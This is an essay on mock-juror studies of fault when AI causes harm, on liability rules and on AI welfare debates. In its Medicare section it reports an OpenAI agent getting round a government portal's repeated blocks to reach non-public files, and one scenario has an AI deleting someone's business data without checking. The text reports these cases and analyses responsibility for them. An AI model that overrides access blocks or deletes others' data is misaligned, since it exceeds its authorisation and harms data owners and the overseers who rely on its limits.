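Jurors may think an AI is partly at fault even if the law rules this out. Real verdicts can't show how often jurors think so, because the verdict form doesn't list the AI. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had 199 mock jurors divide the fault in the same cases three times: with the AI as an option, without it, and after instruction in how fault determines the damages owed.

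Each juror judged two of four cases, which produced 398 records. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the company behind the AI. That company had both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between an AI firm and a storage company.

| Case | What happened | Records that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI and with other software. A scammer used one of the clones, perhaps not the AI's, to trick her husband. | 15.6% |
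| Weight-loss plan | An AI wrote a safe diet with a medical warning. The user added his own advice to fast, which damaged his friend's kidneys. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel. The AI memorised it and reproduced parts of it for strangers. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI deleted a neighbour's business data to free space on a shared server. | 37.1% |

Before they began, the jurors learned that an action counts as legally relevant fault only if a careful person wouldn't have done it, the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and people could have foreseen that kind of harm.

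In the first phase, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both cases (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 25% of the records. About three quarters of those records came from the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the AI had clearly helped to cause the harm.

Jurors who blamed the AI had different ideas about its relationship to the company. One gave the data-loss AI 65% of the fault "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another gave the same AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. That juror's 35% seems to include some fault that belonged to the company.

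Listing the AI on the form beside three other parties may have prompted some of this blame, but people assigned it none in three quarters of the records.

Jurors who saw more mind in AI did not clearly blame it more. The AI's share of the fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, and neither extends above 0.26. This is weak evidence against typecasting because the jurors rated the AI systems they use, not the ones in the cases. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has no self-control could still see an AI that wipes a server as an actor. Most jurors also rated AI's capacity for pain and pleasure at zero, so those ratings varied little and a correlation would be hard to detect.

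### Where the AI's share went

In the second phase, the jurors learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault. They then divided the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user.

Three jurors each assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Once they could no longer blame the AI, their answers differed. The last two columns below show what the author would get for the $100,000 loss if the editor had no money.

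| Juror | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | Payout if the company owes only its own share | Payout if the company can owe the whole amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror A moved all of the AI's 15 points to the company. Juror B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions. Juror C more than doubled the author's share and cut the company's, although nothing in the story had changed.

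Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. How much leakage there is depends on where the fault ought to have gone. On one view the deployer should absorb all of it, as Juror A decided. The other view is that each party should keep its relative share. If the AI had a% of the fault, this means that

new share = old share × 100 / (100 − a)

This reverses the dilution calculation. With a = 15, the author's 10% becomes 11.8%, which Juror B rounded to 12%. Juror B's answer counts as leakage only on the first view, while Juror C's counts on both.

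If the deployer should absorb everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. If each party should keep its relative share, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%: 10 to the victim, 13 to the user and 3 to both. (Two records dropped out because they had given the AI all of the fault.)

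The 73% is hard to interpret as a finding about psychology because it includes people who only rescaled their answers and had not changed their minds about anybody. Whether they should have assigned everything to the deployer is a legal and moral question. The 27% is better evidence that some jurors moved fault onto the victim or user, but it counts movement in only one direction. Juror A gave the company 8 points more than a proportional share, and answers like that don't offset answers like Juror C's, so the percentage doesn't show that victims lose out on average.

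The experiment also lacks a group of jurors who divided the fault among the three human parties from the start, as a real jury would. People may change their answers anyway when they judge a case a second time, so without that group, nobody can tell whether the AI affected Juror C's harsh view of the author. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so it could be correct to assign the AI's share to the user.

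Leakage to users resembles the effect Madeleine Clare Elish describes in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers, even though that person had little control over it. In the archive incident, that person would be the employee who typed "clear out the old stuff".

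Many of the experiments on drivers and users seem to contradict Elish's idea, because people blamed the human less when an AI took part in the harm. But participants in those experiments could also blame the AI. Elish's idea may be more accurate when people can't blame the AI, as in court.

The crumple zone doesn't explain why some jurors blamed the victim, but Valerie Hans's research on real civil juries, in *Business on Trial* (2000), may help. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured individuals. A yard that kept no copy of its own records might therefore get less sympathy from jurors than it expects.

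### When jurors can see the money

How much a misplaced percentage matters depends on the local rules. These are the ones that the mock jurors learned in the third phase:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | A victim with 10% of the fault loses 10% of the compensation. |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault at all gets nothing. |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% of the fault or more gets nothing. |
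| Proportionate liability | Each defendant owes only its own share. |
| Joint and several liability | Any defendant at fault can owe everything due to the victim. |
| Modified joint and several liability | Only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe everything. |

Four of these rules have what Nguyen and colleagues call a liability cliff, where one extra percentage point of fault completely changes the outcome. Under contributory negligence, which Maryland still applies, if a juror assigns the yard 1% of the fault for keeping no backup, the yard gets no compensation.

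A third of the jurors learned the two rules without a cliff, and the rest learned one rule with a cliff and one without. When jurors entered their final percentages, a calculator on the page showed what each defendant would owe. The researchers expected jurors to adjust their findings so that the victim got paid.

Among jurors who had learned a cliff rule, only 10 of 258 records crossed the cliff, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where jurors did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 records crossed them. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. With all four combined, the chance of an answer on the victim's side of the cliff rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

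None of those who crossed the threshold acknowledged the rule or its effect on compensation in their explanations. One cut the author's fault from 20% to zero, the only figure that allows compensation under contributory negligence, and explained that the author couldn't have foreseen what the editor would do. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just below the level that bars compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. The cut to 49% looks like a juror working backwards from the result, but the cut to zero could be an honest change of mind.

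Real jurors may still take the consequences into account. The mock jurors could see their earlier answers on the page, which encourages consistency. Many had also chosen percentages too far from a cutoff for a small adjustment to affect compensation. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the relevant records gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault. The mock jurors also didn't deliberate, hear from a lawyer or face the person who would get nothing. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where this bars compensation. That study compared states rather than randomly assigned groups, so other differences between the states may explain the result.

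### Laws that decide where the fault goes

Lawmakers can make leakage less important by deciding in advance who is liable for harm an AI causes. They could, for example, treat the AI like an employee, since employers generally take on all of an employee's share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for owing the full damages. If the same rule covered AI agents, the storage company would gain nothing by persuading a jury to blame its agent instead.

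Another option is to treat AI as a product, as the European Union's new Product Liability Directive does. The directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that anybody was careless. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it. But the directive wouldn't help the boat-repair yard, because it compensates only individuals and covers lost data only if nobody used the data professionally. No US state has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

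Colorado's S.B. 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. But it does so only for discrimination claims about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it wouldn't apply to deleted invoices.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft in Congress in early December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A rule like this could give the yard a claim against the AI firm, even though they have no contract. That claim would depend largely on what counts as unintended, since the employee did ask the agent to delete something.

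Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. In the manuscript case, the author would get $75,000 instead of $30,000 under Juror C's verdict if the editor couldn't pay. The proposal doesn't address fault that jurors shift to the victim. In 24% of the records that blamed the AI, the fault shifted to the victim alone.

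Under this rule, jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay for everybody. The researchers think this is unlikely because few jurors crossed a threshold where liability changes sharply. But two jurors who had learned the rule did raise the company's fault from zero to 10%. These are only two of about 70 records, and one of the jurors gave a plausible reason, that the company could have trained its AI to ask about medical conditions. The researchers also concede that the rule could be hard on small AI companies.

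### How officials and OpenAI described the Medicare breach

Most incidents never reach a jury, and the public hears about them from companies, officials and the press. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 24 September that OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicines (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got round the blocks and reached non-public files. Albanese said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual.

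Albanese described the agent as an actor. He said it had "infiltrated" a government website, tried other ways to get the information "it wanted" and didn't "accept no for an answer, if you like". But he directed his complaints at OpenAI. He had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and he objected that the company had taken far too long to tell the government and had then only emailed a public mailbox. He said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

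OpenAI's apology used a similar grammar. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to" and that the company "should have handled our response better". This wording presents the models as acting and the company as apologising, but the word "our" links the two, as the tribunal linked Air Canada and its chatbot.

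The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the models had accessed the sites in ways "they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). In Malle and colleagues' path model, this answers the question about intention, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for a break-in. It leaves open whether OpenAI could and should have prevented one. The apology's phrase "a new kind of cyber incident" may make the breach sound harder to foresee, although Kwon also said that it should not have happened.

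Journalists went further in making the agent a character. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) refers to "a rogue AI agent", and Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, wrote of models "going rogue". "Rogue" suggests that an agent has escaped its owner's control, which could excuse the owner but doesn't seem to have done so. Information Age posed the question of who pays when an agent "goes rogue" in the summary of an article headlined *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

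The government drew a similar conclusion in November, when it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). They include considering mandatory reports of "misaligned behaviour" by AI and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences, which Australia already has for foreign bribery, punish an organisation for not stopping someone else's wrongdoing. They suit an AI incident well because a court could convict the company without deciding whether the agent had wanted anything. They also fit the path model's treatment of unintentional harm.

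The breach is a poor test of whether describing an AI as an actor protects a company. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so there were few others to blame. It also waited 84 days to report the breach, and people could blame the company for that whatever they thought of the agent. At most, the case is consistent with the experiment on Dr. A.I., in which describing the AI as an agent barely changed the company's average rating.

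Services Australia, the injured party and the agency that runs the portal, had also been slow. It read OpenAI's email on 11 September but didn't contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese how long the email had sat in the mailbox, he instead gave the date the agency had passed it to the cyber security centre. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public can't tell how much of the delay the reviewers attributed to the agency.

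### Does concern for an AI let its maker off?

None of these statements presents the agent as a victim, but some AI companies have begun to treat their models as things people might be able to wrong. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but said it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status.

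In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots completely and should not give them moral or legal responsibility, because treating machines like people leads to bad decisions about who is responsible. In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant extend the argument to legal status. If the law made an AI a person, a company could run its riskiest business through the AI and leave it with no money, so anyone it injured could sue the AI but would collect nothing.

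This second argument is strong, but it is about legal personhood, not suffering. Being a legal person doesn't depend on feeling pain, since companies are legal persons and dogs are not. The storage company could use an AI "person" as a shield even if every juror were certain that the agent felt nothing.

But dogs are also the best example of how a creature can deserve protection while its owner remains responsible for the harm it does. The law forbids cruelty to a dog, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites a visitor. People may well forgive a dog that a previous owner beat, but they don't usually conclude that the present owner had no duty to keep it on a lead. Concern for an AI's welfare can even add to a company's duties. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems may soon matter morally, and that AI companies have a responsibility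 to prepare for this.

Anthropic's ban fits this pattern, since it restricts what users may do to a model but does not address who is responsible for what the model does. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). He worries that models will become very hard to control if they are trained to treat their own welfare as important. This argument is about safety and bears on blame only indirectly. If he is right, a company that chooses to train its models this way makes harm harder to prevent, which is a reason to blame it more.

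Bryson's earlier worry that humanising machines confuses people about responsibility is a psychological claim, so experiments can test it. The theory of moral typecasting partly conflicts with her claim, because it predicts that people will blame a company more when they see its AI as able to suffer. If the theory is right, a company that wants to avoid blame should not talk about its AI's feelings.

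Researchers could test whether the storage company's policy against abusing its agent changes how much people blame the company for the yard's loss. They would show the policy to half of a group of mock jurors and ask all of them how much the company is to blame. The policy might also make the company look kind, so another group should read about an equally kind policy that has nothing to do with AI. Lawyers could use the results to decide whether to mention the policy in court. The results wouldn't establish whether the agent can suffer or who ought to pay the yard, and a legislature can make the storage company liable even if every juror blames the agent.
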